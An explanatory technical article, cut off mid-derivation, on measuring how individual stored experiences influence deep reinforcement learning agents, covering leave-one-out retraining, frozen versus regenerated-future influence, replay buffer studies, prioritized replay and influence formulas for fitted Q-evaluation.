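# Estimating the influence of stored experiences on deep reinforcement learning agents

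## Stored experience in reinforcement learning and what its influence means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, chess and Atari games, to control robots and to shape the answers of large language models. Many of these programs keep a record of each step they take and learn from the same records many times. It can be useful to know how much one record, or a group of them, changed what the program ended up doing. An engineer whose walking robot keeps falling might want to find the records that led to the falls. A doctor who reads that a new treatment rule looks good on old hospital data might want to know whether that result depends on a few unusual patients.

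### How an agent learns from what it stores

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then produces a reward $r$, which is a single number, and a next state $s'$. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, the action might be the force at each motor, and the reward might grow with forward speed. Together, $(s, a, r, s')$ make up one experience, often called a transition. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the mathematical form of the reward doesn't need to be known, as long as samples of it are available. Such an agent therefore gets most of its information from experiences.

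A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions, often by giving each action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end state. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

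To compare actions, many agents also learn a Q-function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines $Q_\pi(s,a)$ as the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The definition has a useful consequence: the value of an action now equals the reward it brings, on average, plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. An estimated Q-function rarely satisfies that equation exactly, and the gap on one experience is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

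$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a), \qquad a' \text{ chosen by } \pi \text{ in } s'.$$

The first two terms form the target. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the estimated value is 10 for the next state-action pair and 8 for the current one, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the TD error is 10 − 8 = 2. Training then raises $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards the target. When $s'$ ends the episode, the target is the reward alone because no later rewards follow.

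The target includes the Q-function's own estimate of the next step. A change in the value of one state therefore spreads to the states that lead to it, and then to earlier ones, so a single record can shift estimates far from where the agent collected it.

In deep reinforcement learning the Q-function and the policy are both neural networks. Agents that train the two side by side go by the name of actor-critic methods, with the policy as the actor and the Q-function as the critic. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, set out the loop for one such method, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient. In outline it repeats five steps:

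1. Draw a batch of experiences at random from the replay buffer, the store of past experiences.
2. Adjust the Q-function to reduce the squared TD error on that batch. The next-step value in the target comes from a separate copy of the Q-function, the target Q-function.
3. Adjust the policy so that, in the states of the batch, it prefers actions to which the Q-function gives higher values.
4. Take an action in the environment with the adjusted policy.
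5. Store the resulting experience in the buffer.

An experience can come up in step 1 many times, long after the agent collected it. Hiraoka and colleagues note that the buffer typically grows by one experience per pass, and that training typically takes between a thousand and a million passes. The agent can reuse experiences this much because the record $(s, a, r, s')$ describes the environment and stays true whichever policy picked the action. Step 2 fills in the next action $a'$ from the current policy. Learning from data that older or different policies produced is called off-policy learning.

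On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that an on-policy method clears its rollout buffer after every policy update, whereas a replay buffer persists and loses its oldest transitions only when it is full. A rollout is a sequence produced by running a policy, such as an episode in a control task or a whole response from a language model. The standard example of an on-policy method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the current policy fills the buffer, and the training program takes several gradient steps on small batches from it, then empties the buffer.

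PPO discards its data because parts of each record go out of date as the policy changes. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) list what a record contains: the state, action and reward, the probability that the policy gave the action when choosing it, and an estimate of the advantage. The advantage is how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it removes the incentive to move the new probability too far from the stored one. The stored probability and advantage both depend on the policy that collected the record, so after a few updates they no longer describe the current policy.

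### Influence as a difference

The influence of an experience $e$ is a chosen measure $L$ without the experience minus the same measure with it:

$$\text{influence}(e) = L(\text{learned without } e) - L(\text{learned with } e).$$

Suppose an agent has tried one action in one state three times, each try ended the episode, and the stored rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The natural estimate of the action's value is the average, 1/3. Deleting the first record leaves two zeros and an estimate of 0, so the influence of that record on the estimate is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Deleting either of the other records raises the estimate to 1/2, so each has an influence of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

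| Records deleted | Estimate from the rest | Influence on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| the 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| one of the zeros | 1/2 | +1/6 |
| both zeros | 1 | +2/3 |

The minus sign in the top row means that removing the record lowers the estimate, but it doesn't show whether the record is good or bad. If the true average reward is close to 1/3, the record corrects an estimate that would otherwise be too low. If the 1 was a typing error, the record makes the estimate wrong. For estimates of this kind, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, divide the size of the influence by the size of the estimate. Here the result is 1, which means the entire estimate depends on one record, so a person should check it.

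Influence on other measures does show whether a record helped or hurt, but the meaning of its sign depends on the measure. For a loss, where lower is better, a positive influence means that the loss is higher without the record, so the record helped. In the example, the squared error on the first record is (1 − 1/3)² = 4/9 with the record in the data and (1 − 0)² = 1 without it, an influence of +5/9. The influence of an experience on the loss measured on that same experience is called its self-influence. The same deletion has an influence of −1/3 on the estimate, which is consistent because lowering the estimate raises the error here. For a return, where higher is better, a positive influence means that the agent does better without the record, so the record hurt.

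Papers do not share a sign convention for influence. Gottesman and colleagues and Hiraoka and colleagues subtract in the order given above. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *RL-IF*, but they negate their return-based measure, which then behaves like a loss. Hu and colleagues use the opposite sign from the order above, giving a positive score to a record that raises the return or makes the studied action more likely. Their return scores therefore agree in sign with those of Liu and colleagues, but the sign must be reversed before comparing them with a plain difference in return, such as the one Hiraoka and colleagues compute. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, uses both directions. The effect of switching off a record's update follows the order above, but what Rege calls influence is a rate of change as the record receives more weight, which has the opposite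 sign.

An influence score also means little without knowing what the researchers removed, how they treated the later data, and what they measured. Rege sorts the literature by these three choices and argues that researchers in this area often study different things under similar names.

The removed data may be a single transition, a group of transitions or a whole trajectory, which is the full sequence of steps in an episode. Hiraoka and colleagues define influence for a single experience but score groups of 5,000 in their experiments. Gottesman and colleagues remove transitions for other methods but trajectories for importance sampling, a family of methods that takes a weighted average of whole returns and so cannot use an isolated transition. Liu and colleagues remove only one use of an experience, in a single training batch. This is very different from removing the experience entirely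 in a replay agent, which may draw the same experience many times.

Adding up the influences of individual records also does not reliably give the influence of the group. In the table, each zero has an influence of +1/6, but deleting both gives +2/3, twice the sum. Similarly, ten near-identical records can each have an influence close to zero, because nine similar records remain when one is deleted, even though the ten together determine the outcome. The sum can also be too large. Gottesman and colleagues often found a chain of transitions leading to a high reward in which deleting any single link had the same effect as deleting the whole chain, so the sum would count one effect many times.

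The measure may be the squared TD error on some experience, the return the policy earns when it runs, or the estimated value of a policy that was never run. Estimating that last value from data collected under another policy is called off-policy evaluation, as with the treatment rule and the old hospital records. People usually care most about the return, but measuring it requires running the policy, and it varies a good deal from run to run. Hu and colleagues therefore replace it with a steadier substitute.

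Hu and colleagues also measure a particular behaviour, using the (log) probability of one action in one state. In a driving simulation, they look for the records that made the agent more likely to slow down when it was close behind another car. A record can strongly affect this behaviour while barely affecting the overall return.

A record's apparent influence can also depend on when it is measured. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found that some records looked harmful soon after the update but beneficial after more rounds of training.

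### What a deletion leaves behind

In the example of the three rewards, the remaining records don't depend on the deleted one. But a learning agent collects its own data, and what it collects depends on what it has learned so far. Deleting an early record from the buffer leaves in place every later record that exists because of it.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while button B always gives 1/2. The agent values each button at the average of its stored rewards, or at 0 if it has no records, and presses the button with the higher value. Its buffer starts with one record for B, with reward 1/2. An early trial press of A gives 1, so A now has the higher value. The agent presses A eight more times and receives six 1s and two 0s, with the 0s late enough that A's average never drops to 1/2. A's average is then 7/9, and the agent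 keeps pressing A.

If we delete the lucky first press and leave the other records as they are, A's average becomes 6/8, still above 1/2, and the agent still presses A. Its expected reward per press is 3/4 either way, so the deleted record has zero influence on expected reward. This is frozen-future influence, which keeps all later data unchanged.

Alternatively, we can return to the moment just after that first press and let the agent continue as if it had learned nothing from it. With no record of A, the agent values A at 0 and B at 1/2, so it presses B. The reward is 1/2, which matches its estimate, so it never presses A again. Its expected reward per press is now 1/2, and the influence is 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4. Learning from the lucky press therefore raised the expected reward by 1/4 per press from then on. This is called regenerated-future influence because the changed learner collects its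 own later data.

Both answers are correct, but to different questions. The frozen version measures what the record contributed as an item in the data, given the rest of the data. The regenerated version measures what it contributed to the agent's history, including the eight records that would not have existed without it. The two can even have opposite signs, as Rege proves for a small problem of this type. The frozen version suits someone cleaning a finished dataset, while someone asking why an agent turned out as it did probably needs the regenerated one. The regenerated version is harder to get because it requires new interaction with the environment and an average over many reruns, since reruns differ by chance even with nothing deleted.

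The influence of a stored experience can be measured with the remaining data held fixed or with later data collection allowed to change. The two measures are the same when the learner does not collect the data. For example, a hospital's past records do not change when an analyst refits a model on them. The measures can differ with a replay buffer, because the agent's policy affects what is collected next. Hiraoka and colleagues hold the remaining data fixed, defining influence using a policy and Q-function trained on the buffer minus one experience. In on-policy training, old records are discarded after each round, and a record affects later rounds through the updated policy and the data that policy collects.

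Even the frozen version has a problem besides the computation needed to retrain once for every record, because an agent can learn poorly from data that another agent collected. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. One agent learned from its own play. Its twin had the same design and received the same training batches in the same order, but it started from different random weights and never generated training data. Across 57 games, the passive twin generally failed to learn properly from data that had been enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In a second version of the experiment, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from data that the original kept producing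 without further training. The copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to actions that are rare in the data. The network estimates their value poorly, and an agent that never acts in the environment can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. A larger buffer reduced the problem somewhat but did not remove it.

An agent retrained on a frozen buffer may do much worse than the original even when no experience is deleted. Hiraoka and colleagues describe a leave-one-out procedure that retrains an agent without one experience and compares it with the original. If the comparison uses return, the difference could combine the influence of the missing experience with the drop in performance from learning without interacting with the environment. It is safer to retrain twice on the frozen buffer, once with the experience and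 once without it, and take the difference between those two results.

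## Retraining without part of the buffer, and cheaper signs of importance

Leave-one-out (LOO) needs no approximation, but it requires retraining the agent once for each stored experience, and a replay agent stores too many for this to be practical except on very small problems. Researchers have instead changed or removed large parts of the buffer at once, or ranked experiences by a number the agent already computes.

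### The cost of leave-one-out

Hiraoka and colleagues write out the procedure for an agent that has finished training. It starts from the full buffer, the trained policy and Q-function, and the number of training iterations $I$ that produced them. For each experience in the buffer, it then does the following:

1. Create a new policy and a new Q-function with fresh parameters.
2. Train them for $I$ iterations on the buffer without that experience. Each iteration adjusts the Q-function and then the policy.
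3. Compute the chosen measure for the new pair and subtract the same measure for the original pair.

The new agent never acts in the environment, so the result is a frozen-future influence.

The buffer gains one experience per iteration, so it holds about $I$ experiences after $I$ iterations. LOO retrains an agent for $I$ iterations for each experience, which takes about $I^2$ iterations in total. With $I$ between a thousand and a million, that is between a million and a trillion iterations, and doubling the length of the original run quadruples the total. The extra baseline from the previous section, an agent retrained on the full buffer, adds only $I$ more.

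*Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used actor-critic method, needed about 8,000 seconds to train for 100,000 environment steps. That run stores 100,000 experiences, so retraining once without each of them would take 800 million seconds, or about 25 years on one machine. A thousand machines could finish in a little over nine days, but only for one agent and one random seed. Removing one experience among 100,000 will usually change the result very little, so each retraining would probably need several repeats to distinguish the experience's effect from chance.

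Deleting experiences in groups takes much less computation than deleting them one at a time. With a buffer of a million experiences, using groups of 5,000 reduces the number of retrainings from a million to 200. Even 200 retrainings are a lot for a large agent, and most studies compare just a few agents whose buffers differ in some overall way.

### Comparing whole buffers

Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, studied two properties of the buffer. The first is its capacity, the number of transitions it holds. The second is the age of its oldest transition, measured as the number of training updates since the agent collected it. Dividing this age by the capacity gives the replay ratio, the number of updates per new transition. In the standard setting, the buffer holds a million transitions and the oldest is 250,000 updates old, so the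 ratio is 0.25, or one update for every four steps in the game.

They trained an agent called Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning, on 14 Atari games with three random seeds per game. Every agent made the same number of updates with the same batch size. The table gives the median change in performance relative to the standard setting for some of the combinations they tried.

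| Age of oldest transition (updates) | Capacity 100,000 | Capacity 1 million | Capacity 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −74.9% | −77.4% | −54.6% |
| 2.5 million | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 250,000 | −70.0% | 0 (standard) | +18.3% |
| 25,000 | −31.9% | +16.9% | too costly to run |

Larger buffers mostly did better, and so did fresher ones. However, neighbouring cells in a row or column differ in more than the contents of the buffer. Since the number of updates is fixed, an agent with a larger buffer of the same age collected more data. At a capacity of 10 million and an age of 250,000, the agent took 40 steps in the game per update instead of 4.

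The cleanest comparison is between the standard setting and the cell with 10 million transitions and an age of 2.5 million. Both agents have a replay ratio of 0.25, so they collected the same amount of data, but the one that kept each transition ten times as long did 28.7% better. Discarding old transitions therefore hurt the agent, which in the terms used here is a negative influence on return. Because each agent collected its own later data, this is closer to a regenerated-future influence than to the frozen kind that LOO measures.

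Old records mattered most in two games where rewards are rare, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. With a capacity of 10 million records, cutting the maximum age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates improved performance in most games but greatly reduced it in these two. Fedus and colleagues suggest that an agent which samples only from its newest policies doesn't find the rare rewards.

The value of old records also depended on the agent. Fedus and colleagues repeated the tenfold increase in capacity with Deep Q-Network (DQN), the simpler agent on which Rainbow builds. Its performance rose 0.1% at a fixed replay ratio and fell 0.4% at a fixed maximum age. They then tested the four parts that distinguish their version of Rainbow from DQN on 20 games, adding them to DQN one at a time and removing them from Rainbow one at a time.

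Only n-step returns accounted for the difference. An n-step target uses several consecutive observed rewards, three in most of these experiments, before relying on the Q-function's estimate, whereas a one-step target uses a single reward. Adding n-step returns to DQN let it benefit from the larger buffer, and removing them from Rainbow eliminated its benefit.

Fedus and colleagues could only partly explain this. N-step targets vary more from sample to sample, and a larger buffer may offset some of that variation. When they made the games less random, the gain shrank but did not disappear. An influence score therefore depends on the learning method as well as the record, since the same nine million extra records helped one agent a great deal and another almost not at all.

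### The first experiences

An agent with a replay buffer also trains on its early records more often than on its late ones, because the early ones are available for longer. When this goes too far, the agent can develop what Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), call a primacy bias, a tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages the rest of its learning. A network overfits when it matches a few examples so closely that it does badly on others.

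To provoke the effect, they trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 experiences, they updated it 100,000 times on those alone, then returned to the normal schedule of one update per step. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new experiences, by which time the first 100 made up about one ten-thousandth of its data.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored data to a new agent of the same design as a starting buffer. The new agent's returns rose quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The data was good enough to learn from, and the first agent performed poorly because its network had already trained on that data too much.

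This exposes a weakness in leave-one-out (LOO) as described above. During retraining, every experience is available from the first iteration, while the original agent started with almost none. An agent that failed through primacy bias might do far better when retrained this way, even with nothing deleted. Every record in the buffer would then look harmful under LOO, because the improvement would be attributed to its removal. The passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues show the opposite risk, that retraining does worse and every record looks helpful. Using an agent retrained on the full buffer as the baseline guards against both.

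Nikishin and colleagues also tested a remedy on SPR, an agent for Atari games, and on SAC and DrQ, two agents for simulated robots and other control tasks. At regular intervals, they reset the last layers of the network, or the whole network for SAC, to new random parameters and left the buffer unchanged.

| Agent | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 501 | 656 |
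| DrQ | 569 | 762 |

These scores are averages over the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few extreme runs. For each agent, Nikishin and colleagues report the best setting they found with resets and the best without. The gain is fairly clear for SPR and DrQ, but the 95% confidence intervals for SAC overlap. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and they more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. They made no major difference on tasks where the agent already did well.

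Periodically emptying the buffer severely hurt performance, so the stored experiences remained valuable even where earlier training on them had done harm. In one run of DrQ, about 2% of the stored trajectories reached the goal, yet the agent started learning only after resets.

Researchers now disagree more about the cause of the effect than about the effect itself. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of why networks lose the ability to learn during long training, reports that researchers have moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards causes they can measure inside the network, such as units that have stopped responding and parameters that have grown too large. Hiraoka and colleagues later found a similar bias towards older experiences when they scored experiences individually.

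### Removing groups of trajectories

The studies so far show how a type of data affects an agent in general. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) tried to explain single decisions by identifying the data behind them. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting during training, so frozen-future and regenerated-future influence are the same.

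Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the agent's action in a given state. Checking every possible set is not feasible, so they proceed in five steps:

1. Pass each trajectory through a neural network trained on sequences and average its outputs, which gives one list of numbers per trajectory.
2. Sort the trajectories into clusters with similar lists. The clustering method, X-means, chooses the number of clusters itself.
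3. Combine the lists of all trajectories into one summary of the dataset, and make a similar summary of the dataset without each cluster.
4. Train a new agent without each cluster, with the same algorithm, starting weights and settings as the original.
5. In the state of interest, find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original's. If several tie, choose the one whose dataset summary is closest to that of the full dataset, and attribute the decision to the cluster that it did not see.

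The last rule reflects the original aim, since it favors the smallest change to the data that changes the action. The method also needs only modest compute. For the Atari game *Seaquest*, the 717 trajectories were cut into pieces of 30 steps, which formed 8 clusters, so the method needed 8 retrainings.

In a small grid-world where the agent must reach a goal and avoid lava, agents trained without one of the ten clusters chose a different action from the original agent in 2% to 14% of states. Three of the clusters received all the attributions, and Deshmukh and colleagues say the influential ones contain information about goals and lava. In one example, the agent's move in a cell was attributed partly to trajectories far from that cell, which is plausible because a change in one value spreads to earlier states.

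The Seaquest results are harder to accept. The original agent had an estimated value of 86.0 at the start of the game. The table ranks the clusters by how little removing them changed the dataset summary.

| Cluster removed | Change in dataset summary (scaled) | Estimated value without it | States with a different action | Share of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 87.3 | 93% | 31% |
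| 7 | 0.31 | 89.2 | 92% | 26% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 50.9 | 92% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 58.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 70.9 | 92% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 94% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 57.6 | 90% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 66.7 | 92% | 4% |

Each of the eight agents retrained without one cluster disagreed with the original in at least 90% of states. If any two different actions count as equally far apart, as they do in the paper's measure of disagreement, most of these agents tie in most states, and the tie-breaking rule determines which cluster gets the attribution. The attributions do follow the change in the dataset summary almost exactly. Removing cluster 3 cut the estimated value from 86.0 to 3.0, yet that cluster received only 3% of the attributions.

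It is unclear how much of this widespread disagreement comes from the missing data. The twin agents of Ostrovski and colleagues disagreed in most states even after training on identical batches. Those twins had different starting weights, which Deshmukh and colleagues avoided, but a small change in data can also alter the course of training. Deshmukh and colleagues did not train a second agent on the complete dataset in a slightly different order, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect when nothing is missing.

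Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's estimated value matches or exceeds that of every agent trained on less data. In their reproduction study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) list first, among the claims they set out to check, that fewer trajectories lead to a lower initial value. In Seaquest, two of the eight agents trained on less data, those without clusters 5 and 7, had slightly higher estimated values than the original. These values are estimates by a Q-function, not scores from play, so a difference of one to three points may mean little, though a fall from 86 to 3 is much harder to dismiss.

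In a second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) covered the grid-world, Seaquest and a simulated running robot. Code was available only for the grid-world, so they rebuilt the other two experiments. They conclude that the method is effective, but their human study suggested that people find its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

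In the original human study, ten people who knew the grid-world chose the trajectory they thought best explained an action, and 70% of the time they picked one from the method's cluster. In another task, they found one of the method's trajectories about as relevant as a random one. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the disagreements as cases where people failed to see what drove the agent. That may be right, but the study has no independent record of the true cause, so it cannot show whether the people or the method's attributions were wrong.

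Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours, so explaining a decision by pointing to a whole trajectory is too coarse. They attribute decisions to shorter segments instead. Cutting the Seaquest data into 30-step pieces partly addresses this objection, but attributing a decision to a cluster of these pieces still doesn't give a score for a single transition.

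### What a TD error measures

Replay agents already compute a number for each transition that looks like a measure of its importance. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, used the TD error to decide which experiences an agent should train on. DQN had drawn all stored transitions with equal probability, each about eight times on average. Schaul and colleagues argued that an agent can learn more from some transitions than from others, and gave transition $i$ the probability

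$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon.$$

Here $p_i$ is the priority of transition $i$, $\delta_i$ is its TD error, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that lets transitions with zero error still be sampled. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly priority affects sampling, and at $\alpha = 0$ all transitions are equally likely to be sampled. In a second version, the priority is 1 divided by the transition's rank when the buffer is sorted from largest to smallest absolute TD error, which makes it less sensitive to outliers.

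Drawing some transitions more often distorts the averages that the Q-function should learn. To correct this, the agent multiplies each update by a weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the size of the buffer, and then divides all weights by the largest. Suppose three transitions have priorities 9, 4 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 1/2. The square roots are 3, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 2/3, 1 and 2, or 1/3, 1/2 and 1 after scaling. Probability times weight is 1/6 for each transition, so on average each has the same pull as under equal sampling. In practice, $\beta$ starts lower and reaches 1 only at the end of training.

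On Atari, DQN with prioritized replay beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games, and its median score rose from 48% to 106% of the gap between random play and a human player. The formula is still in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to training language models. But in the experiments of Fedus and colleagues, adding prioritized replay to DQN did not help it benefit from the tenfold larger buffer, where one might expect finding the relevant records to matter most.

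In a toy problem, Schaul and colleagues let an agent consult an oracle, a program that picked the transition whose update would reduce the total error the most. With the oracle, the agent needed far fewer updates. An agent can't readily compute the oracle's choice, so they used the TD error as a substitute. The oracle measures a kind of influence, but of an update the agent hasn't made yet, and the TD error is a rough guide to the same thing. It indicates how much the agent could still learn from a transition, while the influence of a stored experience concerns what the agent has already learned from it.

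A transition can have a small TD error and still have a large influence on the agent. Suppose an agent has stored only one transition for an action, which ended the episode with a reward of 1. Its estimate for the action starts at 0, and each update closes half the remaining gap. After ten updates, the estimate is 1023/1024 and the TD error is about 0.001. The transition now has almost no priority, even though the estimate would still be 0 without it.

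Now suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and the buffer holds 500 records of each outcome. The estimate settles at the correct value, 1/2, but every record keeps a TD error of magnitude 1/2 and so has a high priority. Yet deleting one record with reward 1 moves the average only from 0.5 to about 0.4995. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the TD error misleads when learning cannot remove some of the error. They suggest using the change in a transition's error since its last replay instead. This did no better in their preliminary tests, although they note that the games they used were nearly deterministic.

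They also point out that an agent replays some records far more often than others, and they suggest that the replay count roughly indicates how useful a record was. Like influence, the count describes past training, but it measures how much training a record received, not what that training changed. In the two examples, the agent would soon stop replaying the record that taught it everything it knew about one action, and would keep replaying the thousand records it could no longer learn from.

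## How the influence of one transition on a policy's estimated value is computed

When a policy's value is estimated from a fixed dataset, an analyst can sometimes calculate the effect of deleting a record without refitting anything. The estimator has to be simple enough for the effect to be derived algebraically. Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas for Q-functions that average over similar records, for linear Q-functions, and for several forms of importance sampling.

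The formulas build on a fact about averages. If $n$ numbers have mean $m$, deleting one of them, $y$, changes the mean by

$$\frac{m - y}{n - 1}.$$

For the rewards 1, 0 and 0 from the earlier example, this again gives −1/3 and 1/6. Removing a number changes the mean a lot when the number is far from the mean and the average includes few others. The calculation is more complicated in reinforcement learning because the numbers in one average depend on other averages later in the episode.

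The evaluated policy stays fixed, so Rege treats these scores as measures of the estimator's sensitivity rather than of the learner's training history.

### Total and individual influence

Let $\hat v$ be the estimated value of the policy from all $N$ stored transitions, and $\hat v_{-j}$ the estimate from the same data without transition $j$. The total influence of $j$ is

$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v.$$

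The individual influence of $j$ on transition $i$ is the change in the Q-value at the state and action where $i$ starts:

$$I_{i,j} = \hat Q_{-j}(s_i, a_i) - \hat Q(s_i, a_i).$$

A policy's value is its average Q-value at the states where episodes begin, so Gottesman and colleagues compute the total influence by averaging the individual influences over the stored first steps. They use only first steps in which the logged action matches the policy's choice, and they consider only deterministic policies.

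The normalized score described earlier is $|I_j| / |\hat v|$, and the experiments flag transitions that score above 5%. If $j$ is one of the first steps, deleting it also removes a term from the average over first steps. The averaging formula leaves out this change, but the resulting error is small when there are many first steps.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

The estimator at the centre of the method is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed it while looking for policies that obey side conditions, such as a simulated racing car that must keep to its lane. To check a condition without driving the car, they needed to estimate a policy's value from old data. FQE does this with a series of ordinary regressions:

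1. Start with any Q-function, $Q_0$.
2. For every stored transition, compute the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, \pi(s'_i))$, where $\pi$ is the policy under evaluation.
3. Fit a new Q-function $Q_k$ that predicts $y_i$ from $(s_i, a_i)$.
4. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is complete, then read the policy's value from the last Q-function at the starting states.

FQE closely resembles fitted Q-iteration, an older method for finding a good policy. The difference is that FQE's target uses the given policy's action instead of the best available action.

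Suppose the data contain four transitions. Two go from a first state to a second state with reward 0. The other two start in the second state and end the episode, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $Q_0 = 0$, the first regression gives the first state a value of 0 and the second state a value of 1/2. In the next round, the targets for the first state become 0 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. The estimates stay the same in later rounds, so the estimated value of the policy is 0.45.

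### Averaging over neighbours

For their experiments, Gottesman and colleagues use a version in which the Q-value at a state-action pair is the average target of all stored transitions that start within a distance $R$ of it. Actions are discrete, and pairs with different actions count as infinitely far apart.

Two $N \times N$ matrices record who is near whom. Let $N_i$ be the number of transitions that start near the start of $i$, counting $i$ itself. Let $N'_i$ be the number that start near the place where $i$ lands, meaning its next state paired with the policy's action there. Then

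$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/N_i & \text{if } j \text{ starts near the start of } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad M'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/N'_i & \text{if } j \text{ starts near the landing point of } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Multiplying a list of numbers by $M$ replaces each entry with the average over its neighbours. Write $\mathbf r$ for the list of rewards, $\mathbf q'$ for the values at the landing points and $\mathbf q$ for the values at the starts. The value at a landing point is the average, over the transitions near it, of reward plus discounted value at the next landing point:

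$$\mathbf q' = M'(\mathbf r + \gamma \mathbf q').$$

Substituting the right-hand side into itself again and again gives $\mathbf q' = M'\mathbf r + \gamma M'^2 \mathbf r + \gamma^2 M'^3 \mathbf r + \dots$, with one term for each step into the future. Averaging once more gives the values at the starts:

$$\mathbf q = M(\mathbf r + \gamma \mathbf q') = \Phi\, \mathbf r, \qquad \Phi = M\left(I + \gamma M' + \gamma^2 M'^2 + \dots\right).$$

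The estimated values are therefore a fixed matrix $\Phi$ times the rewards, where $\Phi_{ik}$ is the amount by which the value at $i$ rises if the reward of transition $k$ rises by 1. Gottesman and colleagues keep one term of the sum per round of FQE. They note that this cut-off makes no difference when all trajectories end and there are more rounds than steps in the longest one.

### Two routes for a deletion

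The transition to delete, $j$, has the target $y_j = r_j + \gamma q'_j$. In the first route, $j$ is one of the neighbours of $i$, so $q_i$ is an average that contains $y_j$, and the rule for averages applies directly.

Along the second route, the deletion acts on transitions that come earlier in an episode. Suppose $j$ is near the landing point of some transition $k$. The value there, $q'_k$, is also an average that contains $y_j$, so it changes by $(q'_k - y_j)/(N'_k - 1)$. For everything upstream of $k$, this is equivalent to a change in the reward $r_k$ of $\gamma$ times that amount, and $\Phi_{ik}$ converts a change in $r_k$ into a change at $i$. Adding the two routes together gives

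$$I_{i,j} = \underbrace{\frac{q_i - y_j}{N_i - 1}}_{\text{only if } j \text{ is near } i} + \sum_{k \text{ landing near } j} \gamma\, \Phi_{ik}\, \frac{q'_k - y_j}{N'_k - 1}.$$

In the four-record example, number the first steps 1 and 2, the record with reward 1 as 3, and the remaining record as 4. The matrices are

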